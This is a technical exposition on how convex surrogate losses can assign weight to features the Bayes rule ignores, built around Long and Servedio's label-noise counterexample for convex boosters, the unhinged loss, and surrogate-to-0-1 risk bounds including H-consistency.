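If the log-odds of the label are linear, no condition on the features is needed. Logistic regression can then match η(x) at every point, so r(x) is zero everywhere and any feature that does not appear in the log-odds passes the test. The same holds for the exponential loss. A feature in the log-odds gets a weight even if the Bayes rule ignores it, but the weight is harmless, like the one on smoking.

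The best-known case with linear log-odds has two Gaussian classes. Suppose the features have mean μ when the label is +1 and −μ when it is −1, with the same covariance matrix Σ in both classes. The quadratic terms in the two log-densities cancel, so the log-odds are 2(Σ⁻¹μ)·x plus a constant that depends on the class sizes. If the features are uncorrelated within each class and have equal variances, the weights are proportional to the difference between the class means, so the Bayes rule ignores any feature with the same mean in both classes. If the features are correlated, however, a feature with equal means can be core, because it can help cancel noise in another feature.

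Minimising any other convex loss also gives the right direction here, whatever the class sizes. The Jensen argument still applies because, given the index (Σ⁻¹μ)·x, the mean of each feature is linear in the index and the same for both labels. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) shows that the loss needn't even be convex if the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the score has no intercept. For weights w, the margin is then normal with mean w·μ and a standard deviation proportional to the length of w. Among weights of a given length, those pointing along μ give the largest mean margin with the same spread, and therefore the lowest expected value of any strictly decreasing loss.

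In the Gaussian model, a feature can also be spurious in the everyday sense and still be used by the Bayes rule. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) studies a core feature with class means ±μ_c and a spurious feature with means ±μ_s, whose sign follows an attribute that usually agrees with the label. The optimal weights on the spurious and core features are proportional to (μ_s, μ_c) in the group where the attribute agrees with the label, and to (−μ_s, μ_c) in the group where it disagrees. The Bayes rule for each group therefore uses the spurious feature, and so does the Bayes rule for the two groups mixed together, unless the groups are equally large. If the attribute agrees with the label in 95% of cases, the spurious feature adds at most log(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 to the log-odds of the mixture, however extreme its value, whereas its contribution to a linear score grows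 without limit.

### Square loss and limits on the weights

Practitioners often limit or penalise the length of the weight vector during training. The Jensen argument can then fail, because moving the weight w₂c from x₂ onto x₁ can make the vector longer.

Vijaykumar and Reich work out the effect for the square loss, (1 − m)², which is lowest at a score of 2η − 1. They assume that this function is linear, with weights β*, and that the features have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Minimising the square loss under a limit on the length of the weights gives

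(Σ + λI)⁻¹Σβ*,

where λ is zero if the limit has no effect and grows as the limit tightens. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, Σ is the identity matrix and every weight shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1 + λ). The predictions do not change, and an ignored feature stays at zero.

Correlated features shrink unequally. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and that only x₁ has a weight in β*. The formula then gives x₂ a weight equal to

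λρ/(1 + λ − ρ²)

times the weight on x₁. With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 1, this ratio is 0.59. If the features are normal, such a classifier disagrees with the Bayes rule on 7.5% of cases, although unlimited training without a penalty would have left x₂ out. Splitting a weight between two correlated features gives nearly the same score with a shorter weight vector, so the penalty favours the split.

The simulations in the same paper show both effects. Vijaykumar and Reich drew two features uniformly between −1/8 and 1/8, with the probability of a positive label equal to 1/2 + x₁ − 3x₂. Under a tight limit, the square loss reached zero excess 0-1 risk as the sample grew when the features were uncorrelated, but not when they were correlated. Their theorem doesn't cover the logistic loss, but it behaved the same way, probably because such small features and weights keep the scores close to zero, where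 the logistic loss is almost quadratic.

They then made the log-odds, rather than the probability, linear in the features. Both losses still found the best classifier when the features were independent and normal, but neither did when they were independent and uniform between −1 and 1, with true weights (1, −3). Logistic regression without a limit would be correctly specified in that simulation, so its failure comes from the limit. Both features are core, and the extra errors come from the wrong ratio between their weights. An independent ignored feature would still have had zero weight under the limit, because setting its weight to zero shortens the weight vector without changing the other weights.

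### A feature that stands in for a curve

The term with g matters when the log-odds of the label are nonlinear in x₁ and x₂ varies with x₁ in a similarly nonlinear way. Suppose that x₁ takes the values ±1 and ±5 equally often, and that the label matches the sign of x₁ with probability 0.8 at ±1 and 0.9 at ±5. The log-odds of a positive label are 1.4 at x₁ = 1 and 2.2 at x₁ = 5, whereas on a line through the origin the second value would be five times the first. Logistic regression on x₁ alone has a weight of 0.53. The probability it gives to the label matching the sign of x₁ is too low at ±1 (0.63 instead of 0.8) and too high at ±5 (0.93 instead of 0.9), but all its predictions match the Bayes rule.

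We now add a feature x₂ that equals the sign of x₁ in a random 95% of cases, regardless of the label. Given x₁, it provides no further information about the label. But its mean given x₁ is 0.9 times the sign of x₁, a step that the linear core-only score lacks. Logistic regression now gives weights of 0.35 on x₁ and 0.73 on x₂. At x₁ = ±1, the prediction therefore takes the sign of x₂, which differs from the sign of x₁ in 5% of those cases, or 2.5% of all cases. Each changed prediction raises the probability of error by 0.6, so the extra feature adds 1.5 percentage points to a Bayes risk of 15%.

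More data would not remove the weight on x₂, but letting the score also use the sign of x₁ would, because the score could then match the log-odds exactly. Constant label noise can also put weight on x₂, because the true probability then stays level on each side of the boundary while the fitted probability keeps rising.

### A feature that carries confidence

The covariance term matters when x₂ changes the probability of the more likely label, but even then x₂ may get no weight. Suppose x₂ measures how reliable x₁ is, as the sharpness of a photograph might, so that a higher x₂ moves η(x) further from 1/2 in whichever direction x₁ indicates. If x₂ is independent of x₁ and the problem is symmetric between the two labels, the covariance is positive on one side of the boundary and equally negative on the other, so the two sides cancel and x₂ gets no weight. Smoking got a weight in the medical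 example because it raised the probability of illness after both test results.

Even then, the weight causes errors only if the linear score overstates the effect of x₂ somewhere. For example, let x₁ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. Let x₂ be independent of x₁ and equally likely to be positive or negative, with magnitude 1 in 98% of cases and 5 in the other 2%. The log-odds are 2x₁ + x₂, with x₂ capped at ±1, so a value of 5 has the same effect as a value of 1. The log-odds therefore always have the sign of x₁, so the Bayes rule ignores x₂.

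The best logistic score without x₂ is 1.67x₁. At that score, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on x₂ is −0.12, so raising that weight slightly above zero lowers the loss. The full minimiser is about 1.87x₁ + 0.68x₂. Its weight on x₂ is a compromise between 1, which would fit the ordinary cases exactly, and 0.2, which would give x₂ the right effect in the extreme cases.

The exponential loss also gives x₂ a weight, with a minimiser of about 0.95x₁ + 0.33x₂. The hinge loss gives x₂ no weight because, as in the medical example, the score f = x₁ minimises the expected hinge loss at every point, and no other linear score does as well. The table compares the three losses for x₁ = +1. Reversing the signs of both x₁ and x₂ reverses the sign of each score.

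| x₂ | Share of all cases | η | Logistic score | Exponential score | Hinge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 24.5% | 0.95 | 2.55 | 1.29 | 1 |
| −1 | 24.5% | 0.73 | 1.19 | 0.62 | 1 |
| +5 | 0.5% | 0.95 | 5.26 | 2.62 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.5% | 0.73 | **−1.53** | **−0.71** | 1 |

The logistic and exponential classifiers both predict the less likely label at the point (1, −5) and at its mirror image (−1, 5). At (1, −5), the logistic model's probability of a positive label is 0.18, but the true probability is 0.73. The two points together make up 1% of cases, and predicting the less likely label raises the probability of error at each by 0.46, so the excess 0-1 risk is 0.46 percentage points, on top of a Bayes risk of 15.8%.

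As extreme cases become more common, the excess risk first rises and then drops to zero. Logistic regression misclassifies the two points as long as the weight on x₂ is more than a fifth of the weight on x₁. The weight on x₂ falls as the share of extreme cases grows, but it stays above that limit until the share reaches about 9.6%. The excess risk is 2.2 percentage points just below this share and zero above it, even though x₂ still has a nonzero weight.

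The hinge loss leaves the ignored feature out here because x₁ has only two values, equal in magnitude, so every score can be exactly at the kink. If x₁ were continuous, almost all scores would lie away from the kink, where the factor φ′(f) + φ′(−f) is −2 for scores between −1 and 1 and −1 for scores outside that range. An independent feature that raised η(x) everywhere would then get a positive weight under the hinge loss too.

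## A worked case: label noise and three losses

In the earlier example, where the classifier used a feature the Bayes rule ignores to approximate a curve, that feature added 1.5 percentage points of error. The same mechanism can add 40 percentage points, as an example with only two features and six data points shows. The hinge, logistic and exponential losses all fail on it. The example is adapted from a construction in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (Long and Servedio, 2008).

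### Six points with noisy labels

Let g be a small positive number, here 0.01. Cases with true label +1 lie at three points, and cases with true label −1 lie at their mirror images through the origin. The names are close to those in the original paper.

| Name | True label +1 | True label −1 | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far points | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 25% |
| Pullers | (g, 5g) | (−g, −5g) | 25% |
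| Penalizers | (g, −g) | (−g, g) | 50% |

Noise then flips each label with probability 0.1. The true label is the sign of x₁, so η is 0.9 where x₁ is positive and 0.1 where it is negative. The Bayes rule predicts the sign of x₁ and errs on 10% of cases. It ignores x₂, which adds no information about the label once x₁ is known. The Bayes rule is linear, so any excess error comes from training.

The original construction has only the three positive points. As van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) point out in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, an intercept then solves the problem trivially, because a classifier that always predicts +1 gets every true label right. With the mirror images included, an intercept cannot lower the minimum expected loss. Swapping every case for its mirror image leaves the distribution unchanged, so the intercepts b and −b give the same expected loss for any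 weights. Since the loss is convex, an intercept of zero, halfway between them, does at least as well.

### Solving for the weights

For weights w₁ and w₂, the margins under the true labels are:

- a = w₁ at the far points
- q = g(w₁ + 5w₂) at the pullers
- p = g(w₁ − w₂) at the penalizers

The classifier matches the Bayes rule when all three are positive. If both weights are positive, it differs from the Bayes rule only when w₂ exceeds w₁, which makes p negative.

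At a point with true margin m, the expected loss is 0.9·φ(m) + 0.1·φ(−m), because one label in ten is flipped. Its slope is

D(m) = 0.9·φ′(m) − 0.1·φ′(−m).

Setting the derivatives of the total expected loss with respect to w₁ and w₂ to zero gives

¼·D(a) + ¼·g·D(q) + ½·g·D(p) = 0,

(5/4)·g·D(q) − ½·g·D(p) = 0.

The second equation reduces to D(q) = 0.4·D(p). Substituting this into the first gives D(a) = −2.4·g·D(p), or −0.024·D(p) when g = 0.01.

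For the logistic loss, D(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) − 0.9. Solving the two conditions numerically gives a = 2.32, q = 0.96 and p = −0.16. These values give D(p) = −0.441, D(q) = −0.176 and D(a) = 0.011, which are in the required proportions. The weights are w₁ = a = 2.32 and w₂ = (q − p)/(6g) = 18.8. For the exponential loss, D(m) = 0.1·e^m − 0.9·e^(−m), and the same steps give w₁ = 1.13 and w₂ = 10.4.

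The hinge case can be solved by hand. D is −0.8 for margins between −1 and 1, and 0.1 for margins above 1. At the kink, where m = 1, D can take any value between these two. Suppose p lies between −1 and 1, so that D(p) = −0.8. The conditions then require D(q) = −0.32 and D(a) = 0.0192. Both values are possible only at the kink, so a = q = 1. This gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = (1/g − 1)/5 = 19.8. The penalizers' margin p is then −0.19, which is within the assumed range.

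| | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (w₁, w₂) | (1, 19.8) | (2.32, 18.8) | (1.13, 10.4) |
| True margin, far points | 1 | 2.32 | 1.13 |
| True margin, pullers | 1 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| True margin, penalizers | **−0.19** | **−0.16** | **−0.09** |
| Surrogate risk, best score on x₁ alone | 0.794 | 0.594 | 0.893 |
| Surrogate risk, both features | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.864 |
| 0-1 risk, best score on x₁ alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
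| 0-1 risk, both features | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.50** |

All three classifiers mislabel the penalizers, which are half of all cases. Each prediction that differs from the Bayes rule's has a 0.9 probability of error instead of 0.1, so the excess 0-1 risk is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5 even though the surrogate risk falls. More data would not help, because these weights already minimise the population surrogate risk.

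### Why the losses favour x₂

A score on x₁ alone gives the far points a margin 100 times that of the near points. Because the label is equally noisy everywhere, all three losses are lowest when every point has the same margin. A single weight on x₁ can't suit both groups, and training sets it to suit the far points. This leaves the near points, the pullers and penalizers, with margins of 0.01 to 0.02, too close to zero to reduce the loss much.

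A weight on x₂ does not affect the far points, where x₂ is zero. Each unit of weight raises a puller's margin by 5g and lowers a penalizer's by g. There are twice as many penalizers as pullers, so the total margin rises by 5g for every 2g it falls. The losses are almost straight lines when the margin is near zero, so a gain in margin at one point offsets an equal drop at another, even if the second point is then misclassified.

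Going from the best score on x₁ alone to the full minimiser of the hinge loss leaves the far points' contribution at 0.050, lowers the pullers' from 0.248 to 0.050, and raises the penalizers' from 0.496 to 0.575. The total hinge loss falls because the decrease of 0.198 is more than twice the increase of 0.079. But the 0-1 loss does not improve at the pullers, which x₁ alone already classified correctly, and the full minimiser misclassifies all the penalizers.

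The first-order test gives the same result. At the positive near points, the best logistic score on x₁ alone gives a positive label a probability of about 0.51 instead of 0.9, and x₂ is positive there on average.

Noise matters because a flipped label turns a large margin into a large loss. Without noise, the hinge loss is zero at weights (100, 0), where the near points have a margin of 1 and the far points a margin of 100. With 10% noise, each far point with a flipped label has a loss of 101 at these weights, and the expected loss is 2.675, far above 0.794.

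The hinge-loss minimiser mislabels the penalizers only if the far points stay at the kink, which requires g to be below e/(2.4(1 − 2e)) for noise rate e. At g = 0.01, the noise rate must exceed about 2.3%. At a noise rate of 10%, g must be below about 0.052. When g is just above that value, the minimiser jumps to weights (1/g, 0), so the classifier doesn't use x₂ and makes no extra errors.

### The general theorem

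Long and Servedio's theorem covers convex potential functions, their term for any loss φ that is convex, never increases with the margin, has a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and tends to zero as the margin grows. For every such loss and every noise rate strictly between 0 and 1/2, there is a value of g for which the loss minimiser gets half of the true labels in the construction wrong, even though the sign of x₁ gets all of them right.

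Long and Servedio give the full proof in the longer version of their paper (2009), using the two conditions above. They set w₂ slightly larger than w₁, so that the penalizers are just on the wrong side of the boundary. They then choose the size of the weights so that the condition for w₂ holds, and vary g until the condition for w₁ holds too. Such a g exists because the two sides of that condition change continuously with g and cross, and it is always below 1/6.

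The value of g depends on both the loss and the noise rate, so the theorem does not give a single distribution on which every convex loss fails at every noise rate, though later papers sometimes describe it that way. At g = 0.01 and 2% noise, for instance, the classifier trained with hinge loss makes no extra errors. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex losses can tolerate noise up to a rate that depends on g.

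The logistic and exponential losses meet the theorem's conditions, but the hinge loss does not, because its derivative jumps at a margin of 1. Reid and Williamson (2010), in *Composite Binary Losses*, include it among the losses the theorem covers, while Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, say it falls outside their definition. The calculation above shows that the hinge loss fails on the six points anyway.

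Boosting can still fail with two common forms of regularisation, early stopping and a fixed limit on the sum of the absolute weights. For early stopping, Long and Servedio rotate the points, which changes the features available to the algorithm but not the geometry, so that the first round of boosting reaches the bad minimiser. For the fixed limit, they use different points, (2g, −g) and (−g, 2g), both labelled positive, with the first slightly more common. When g is small, the limit keeps every margin near zero, where the loss is almost linear, so the minimiser puts all the allowed weight on x₁ and mislabels the second point. The sum x₁ + x₂ would classify both points correctly, so the error here comes from leaving out a useful feature, not from using one that the Bayes rule ignores.

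Similar failures occur with binary features. Long and Servedio generated 100 data sets of 4,000 cases, each with 21 features and 10% label noise. A majority vote of the features always gives the true label. After 100 rounds, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss grows only linearly for wrong predictions. Losses that penalise large mistakes less heavily gave somewhat lower error, but still far more than the majority vote.

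### Is the loss or the linear model to blame?

Many readers took the theorem to show that convex losses were at fault. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, collected dozens of passages that cite it. In most of them, the writers blame convexity or boosting without mentioning that the classifiers were linear. Some researchers therefore turned to non-convex losses. *Smoothly Giving up* (2023) proves that, for one such family, there are weights that classify all the clean points correctly at a value of g where the family's convex members fail.

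Reid and Williamson summarise one of their results as "convexity implies non-robustness", but they use a different notion of robustness. They consider losses meant for estimating probabilities and ask whether label noise changes the best estimate. It usually does. For example, 10% noise turns a probability of 1 into 0.9. This change alone causes no classification errors, because both probabilities are above 1/2. They note that their definition does not directly cover restricted classes of functions, such as linear scores.

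The effect of label noise on the classifier depends on the restriction to linear scores. With noise rate e < 1/2, the probability of a positive label changes from η to (1 − 2e)η + e, which is on the same side of 1/2. Van Rooyen and colleagues use this to prove that any calibrated loss gives the same classifier with and without noise if the score can be any function. Long and Servedio explained in the 2009 version of their paper that linear scores force a choice between many low-loss errors and a few high-loss ones, whereas an unrestricted function can give every prediction the same low confidence, so that all errors have the same low loss.

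Mansour and colleagues use this to argue against blaming the loss. The logistic loss is proper, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probability is the true one, so it seems paradoxical that it leads to a classifier no better than a coin toss on Long and Servedio's data. They extend the negative result to asymmetric proper losses, which need not treat the two labels alike, and show that accuracy on clean labels can then fall to 25%.

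They then describe ModaBoost, a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model with the same losses. They tested it on Long and Servedio's data with four proper losses, one of them asymmetric. Linear classifiers fell to 50% accuracy once g was small enough. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar training cases, reached the Bayes rule at every value of g tested.

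These experiments are weaker evidence than they may seem, because they used the original data, in which every true label is positive. A tree with no splits predicts +1 everywhere and is always right, and a linear classifier with an intercept would be too. But the argument also works for the six symmetric points. A tree that splits once, at x₁ = 0, can give every case on the positive side a probability of 0.9 and every case on the negative side 0.1. A linear classifier can do the same if the sign of x₁ is added as a third feature.

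The errors depend on the combination of loss, model, features and noise, not on the linear class alone. That class contains the Bayes rule, so minimising the 0-1 loss over the same linear scores would give an error rate of 0.10. The class lacks a score of equal size at the far and near points, but this matters only for the surrogate losses. Deleting x₂ would also reduce the error to 0.10, with the same losses and a smaller linear class.

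Mansour and colleagues partly accept this. They blame the linear class, but argue in their discussion that blaming it alone would also go too far. They attribute the problem to parameterisation in general, such as the choice to write a loss as a convex function of a score or a model as a weighted sum. They also observe that the paradox disappears if one minimises the 0-1 loss directly. They are blunter in the abstract of the later conference version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2023), where they write, "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame."

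### A convex loss that label noise does not affect

A convex loss can also fall outside the theorem without a richer model. Van Rooyen and colleagues remove the hinge loss's floor at zero, which leaves the straight line φ(m) = 1 − m. They call this the unhinged loss. It keeps falling below zero as the margin grows, so it is not a convex potential function.

Its resistance to noise follows from one line of algebra. Since φ(m) + φ(−m) = 2 for every margin, the expected loss under noise rate e is

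(1 − e)·φ(m) + e·φ(−m) = (1 − 2e)·φ(m) + 2e.

Noise therefore rescales the loss and adds a constant, neither of which changes the minimiser. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, apart from scaling and shifts, this is the only convex loss for which φ(m) + φ(−m) is constant. Under that condition, φ(m) equals a constant minus φ(−m), which is concave if φ is convex. So φ is both convex and concave, and its graph must be a straight line.

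Because the loss has no lower bound, training must limit the length of the weight vector. The best weights then point along the average of y·x, the label times the features. For the six points with clean labels, this average is (0.2575, 0.0075), and 10% noise multiplies it by 0.8. The weight on x₂ is still non-zero but much smaller than the weight on x₁, so the classifier matches the Bayes rule.

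Strong regularisation has the same effect on the hinge loss. Suppose training adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights. If λ is at least the squared length of the longest feature vector, no margin exceeds 1 at the solution, so the hinge loss equals the unhinged loss on every training example and the two losses give the same solution. On the six points, λ = 1 is enough to reduce the SVM's error from 0.50 to 0.10. Van Rooyen and colleagues also prove that the weights learned with any twice-differentiable convex potential function approach the direction of the unhinged solution as λ grows. Long and Servedio's theorem concerns a different kind of regularisation, which limits the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

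However, a loss can be robust to label noise and still give an inaccurate classifier. The square loss, (1 − m)², is an example. Noise multiplies its linear minimiser by 1 − 2e, so the predictions stay the same. But even with clean labels on all six points, the minimiser's weights are (1.03, 11.0), which mislabel the penalizers, so the classifier makes the same mistakes with and without noise.

Long and Servedio showed in 2021 that the unhinged loss can fail in this way too. Their example has three points, all with label +1 and no noise:

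- (1, 0), with a quarter of the cases
- (g, √(1 − g²)), with a quarter of the cases
- (g, −2g), with half of the cases

The sign of x₁ again always matches the label. For g = 0.01, the average of y·x is about (0.258, 0.240). The score at the third point is 0.01 × 0.258 − 0.02 × 0.240, which is negative, so the classifier misclassifies half the cases. The same happens for every g below 0.0901. Adding mirror images would again make an intercept useless without changing the average. An SVM with λ = 1 has the same weights and makes the same errors, although minimizing the hinge loss without a penalty would separate these points perfectly.

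This happens because the unhinged loss rewards a larger margin equally at every point. The second point's large value of x₂ pulls the weights towards that point, even though x₁ alone already classifies it correctly. The hinge loss would stop rewarding the second point once its margin reached 1, and the exponential loss would shift most of its emphasis to the misclassified third point. Flipped labels cannot change the direction of the unhinged loss's weight vector, because that loss rewards margin equally at every point.

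The unhinged loss has a mixed record on real data. Van Rooyen and colleagues flipped labels in several standard data sets and averaged the errors over 125 trials. On the iris flower data with 40% noise, the error rate was 13% with the unhinged loss and 35% with the hinge loss. On another data set, with no added noise, it was 19% with the unhinged loss and 5% with the hinge loss. Long and Servedio point out that the unhinged classifier is closely related to naive Bayes, a simple method that often works well when each class forms a roughly round cluster.

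*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) applies the idea to neural networks with many classes. It takes the cross-entropy loss, the multi-class form of the logistic loss, and subtracts its average over all possible labels. The result is a linear loss, equal to the average of all the class scores minus the score of the labelled class. The paper proves that, among convex losses that treat the classes alike and never increase with the score of the labelled class, this is the only non-trivial one whose sum over all labels is constant.

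On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network trained with 40% of its labels wrong reached 86.2% accuracy with the unhinged loss and 69.7% with cross-entropy. With clean labels, the two losses gave nearly equal accuracy, at 93.0% and 93.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the ranking depended on other training choices. When 20% of labels were changed to similar classes, accuracy was 59.1% with the unhinged loss and 63.7% with cross-entropy under one learning-rate schedule, but 70.3% and 66.9% under another.

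These gains are not direct evidence about the six-point example, because cross-entropy can fail in deep networks for a different reason. A deep network's scores are flexible enough to avoid the trade-off between far and near points, but the network can memorise individual flipped labels.

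## Error guarantees that hold for any distribution

The hinge, logistic and exponential losses are all calibrated. For every calibrated loss, a theorem limits the excess 0-1 risk on any distribution, based on how far the surrogate risk is above its minimum over all scoring functions. This is consistent with the 40 percentage points of error that all three losses add on the six noisy points, because linear scores may be unable to reach that minimum.

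### From surrogate risk to 0-1 risk

The excess surrogate risk of a score is its expected surrogate loss minus the lowest expected surrogate loss that any function of the features could achieve. In *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization*, Zhang (2004) studied how closely a classifier trained on a convex loss can approach the Bayes risk. Bartlett and colleagues simplified and extended Zhang's results into a general method for converting excess surrogate risk into a bound on how far the classifier's error exceeds the Bayes risk.

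Take a point where the Bayes rule predicts +1, and let θ = 2η − 1. The expected loss at a score s is

((1 + θ)/2)·φ(s) + ((1 − θ)/2)·φ(−s).

At s = 0 this equals φ(0), and its slope is θ·φ′(0), which is negative for all three losses. A convex function that is falling at zero is at least as high everywhere to the left of zero. A score with the wrong sign therefore has an expected loss of at least φ(0), which exceeds the lowest possible expected loss at that point by

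ψ(θ) = φ(0) − (lowest expected loss when η = (1 + θ)/2).

By symmetry, the same holds where the Bayes rule predicts −1, with θ = |2η − 1|. The argument works for any convex loss with a negative slope at zero, and Bartlett and colleagues prove that these are exactly the convex losses that are calibrated.

| Loss | Lowest expected loss | ψ(θ) | Limit on the excess 0-1 risk, given excess surrogate risk E |
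|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 − θ | θ | E |
| Logistic | entropy of the label | ½(1 + θ)·log(1 + θ) + ½(1 − θ)·log(1 − θ) | √(2E) |
| Exponential | √(1 − θ²) | 1 − √(1 − θ²) | √(2E) |

The last column comes from averaging over all points. Each prediction that differs from the Bayes rule's adds θ to the 0-1 risk and at least ψ(θ) to the surrogate risk. For the hinge loss these are the same number, so the excess 0-1 risk is at most the excess hinge risk. For the other two losses ψ is a convex curve, and Jensen's inequality gives

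ψ(excess 0-1 risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

For the logistic and exponential losses, an excess error of θ requires an excess surrogate risk of at least θ²/2, so the excess error is at most the square root of twice the excess surrogate risk. If the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, the excess error is at most 1 percentage point for the hinge loss, but the bound for the logistic and exponential losses is about 14 points.

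Bartlett and colleagues show that no tighter bound that depends only on the excess surrogate risk holds for every distribution. For example, if η is 0.51 everywhere and the score is just below zero everywhere, the classifier always predicts the less likely label, and its excess 0-1 risk is 0.02. The excess hinge risk is also 0.02, but the excess logistic and exponential risks are each about 0.0002.

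The square root comes from the curvature of the loss at zero. For small θ, the expected loss near s = 0 is approximately φ(0) + θ·φ′(0)·s + ½φ″(0)·s², and the minimum of this parabola is θ²·φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) below φ(0). Any smooth loss with φ″(0) > 0 therefore has a ψ that is quadratic near zero. The hinge loss is linear near zero, so its ψ is linear. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, smoothed the kink in the hinge loss and found that more smoothing weakens the guarantee. They also point out that these inequalities are a poor guide to choosing a loss, since they don't show how small the excess surrogate risk will be after training.

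### The bound on the six points

At each of the six points η is 0.9 or 0.1, so the lowest possible expected hinge loss is 0.2. The best linear score has a hinge risk of 0.675, which is 0.475 above that minimum. The excess 0-1 risk is 0.40, which is less than 0.475, so the bound holds.

| | Hinge | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate risk of the best linear score | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.864 |
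| Lowest surrogate risk of any function | 0.200 | 0.325 | 0.600 |
| Excess surrogate risk | 0.475 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Limit on the excess 0-1 risk, from ψ | 0.475 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Limit when \|2η − 1\| is known to be 0.8 | 0.475 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| True excess 0-1 risk | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last of these limits assumes low noise, meaning that |2η − 1| is at least h at every point. Each wrong prediction then adds at least ψ(h)/h to the surrogate risk for each unit it adds to the 0-1 risk, because ψ(θ)/θ never falls as θ grows. The bound is therefore linear for every calibrated convex loss. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) proves a slightly looser version and extends it to classification where an adversary may shift each case's features slightly.

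These bounds are all too loose to reassure a user, and they can rank a worse classifier above a better one. The best hinge score on x₁ alone makes no more errors than the Bayes rule. But its hinge risk is 0.794, so the upper bound on its excess error is 59 percentage points, which is higher than the bound for the classifier that mislabels half of all cases.

### Estimation error and approximation error

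Bartlett and colleagues split the excess surrogate risk in the same way as the excess 0-1 risk:

- The estimation error is the trained score's surrogate risk minus that of the best score in the class.
- The approximation error is the best score's surrogate risk minus the lowest surrogate risk of any function.

The two parts of the excess 0-1 risk need not match those of the excess surrogate risk. For the hinge loss on the six points they are completely reversed:

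| | Estimation error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge risk | 0 | 0.475 |
| 0-1 risk | 0.40 | 0 |

The trained score has the lowest hinge risk of any linear score. Its excess 0-1 risk is still entirely estimation error, because the sign of x₁ is a linear classifier that matches the Bayes rule.

Bartlett and colleagues still split the excess surrogate risk into estimation error and approximation error, because an algorithm can often make the estimation error small. Their guarantee is useful when the approximation error is also small. Logistic regression on the medical example has zero approximation error.

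### H-consistency bounds

A natural improvement is to compare the trained score only with scores that training could have chosen. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, develops such guarantees under the name of H-consistency bounds, where H stands for the class of allowed scores. They have the form

(0-1 estimation error) + M₀₁ ≤ Γ(surrogate estimation error + M_φ),

where Γ is a function such as a multiple of its argument or a square root.

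The two extra terms are minimizability gaps. The gap for a given loss is the lowest expected loss that a single score in the class can achieve, minus the lowest expected loss achievable if a different score from the class could be used at each x. The gap is zero if one score in the class is best at every x, and it is never larger than the approximation error.

The minimizability gap can be smaller than the approximation error when training limits the size of the scores. Let x₁ be +1 or −1, let the label equal x₁ with probability 0.9, and allow only scores w·x₁ with w between −0.5 and 0.5. The best allowed score is 0.5·x₁, with a hinge risk of 0.6. The unrestricted minimum is 0.2, so the older bound allows this score 40 percentage points of extra errors, although it makes none. The minimizability gap is zero because no allowed score does better at either value of x₁. At any point, a score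 with the wrong sign has an expected hinge loss at least θ/2 above that of the best allowed score, so the excess 0-1 risk is at most twice the sum of the estimation error and the gap. Both are zero here, so the new bound correctly allows no extra errors.

Zhong derives Γ for linear scores w·x + b with limits on the length of w and on |b|. For the hinge loss, Γ divides its argument by min(B, 1), where B is the limit on |b|. The limit on w doesn't appear because the bound must hold for every distribution, including one with all its cases at x = 0, where the score equals b whatever the weights are. For the exponential loss, ψ keeps its earlier form up to θ = tanh(B), then continues as the straight line 1 − cosh(B) + θ·sinh(B).

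On the six points, however, the new bound gives the same number as the old one. If the intercept can be as large as 1, then for any single point some linear score reaches the ideal value of +1 or −1 there, so the hinge gap is the full 0.475. The 0-1 gap is zero, so the bound becomes 0.40 ≤ 0 + 0.475. Zhong acknowledges that the gap is a property of the class and the distribution, and that one cannot hope to estimate or minimise it. A user who knows only the training data and the fitted weights therefore cannot evaluate the bound.

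### Smooth losses with linear bounds

Smooth losses are easier to optimise than the hinge loss, but the usual ones have square-root guarantees. Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, construct convex losses that are smooth and still have a linear guarantee. One of them is

- 2 − m for margins between −1 and 1
- e^(1 − m) for margins above 1
- 2 + e^(−1 − m) for margins below −1.

The pieces meet with equal slopes, so the loss has no kinks. The straight middle section gives the linear bound. The expected loss is 2 − θ at a score of magnitude 1 with the right sign and at least φ(0) = 2 at any score with the wrong sign, so ψ(θ) ≥ θ, as for the hinge loss. Positive curvature causes the square root, and the straight section removes that curvature. The paper's introduction incorrectly attributes the square root to vanishing curvature near the origin.

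Mohri and Zhong compared this kind of loss with the logistic loss on a biased coin, with η between 0.5001 and 0.6. They calculated the excess 0-1 risk and the excess surrogate risk exactly, so neither sampling nor optimisation affected the comparison. The excess 0-1 risk was proportional to the excess surrogate risk for the new losses, and to its square root for the logistic loss. When they shrank the straight section of the new losses to almost nothing, the square-root relationship returned. The paper also reports a gain of 2.6% over cross-entropy for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with label errors that depended on the image.

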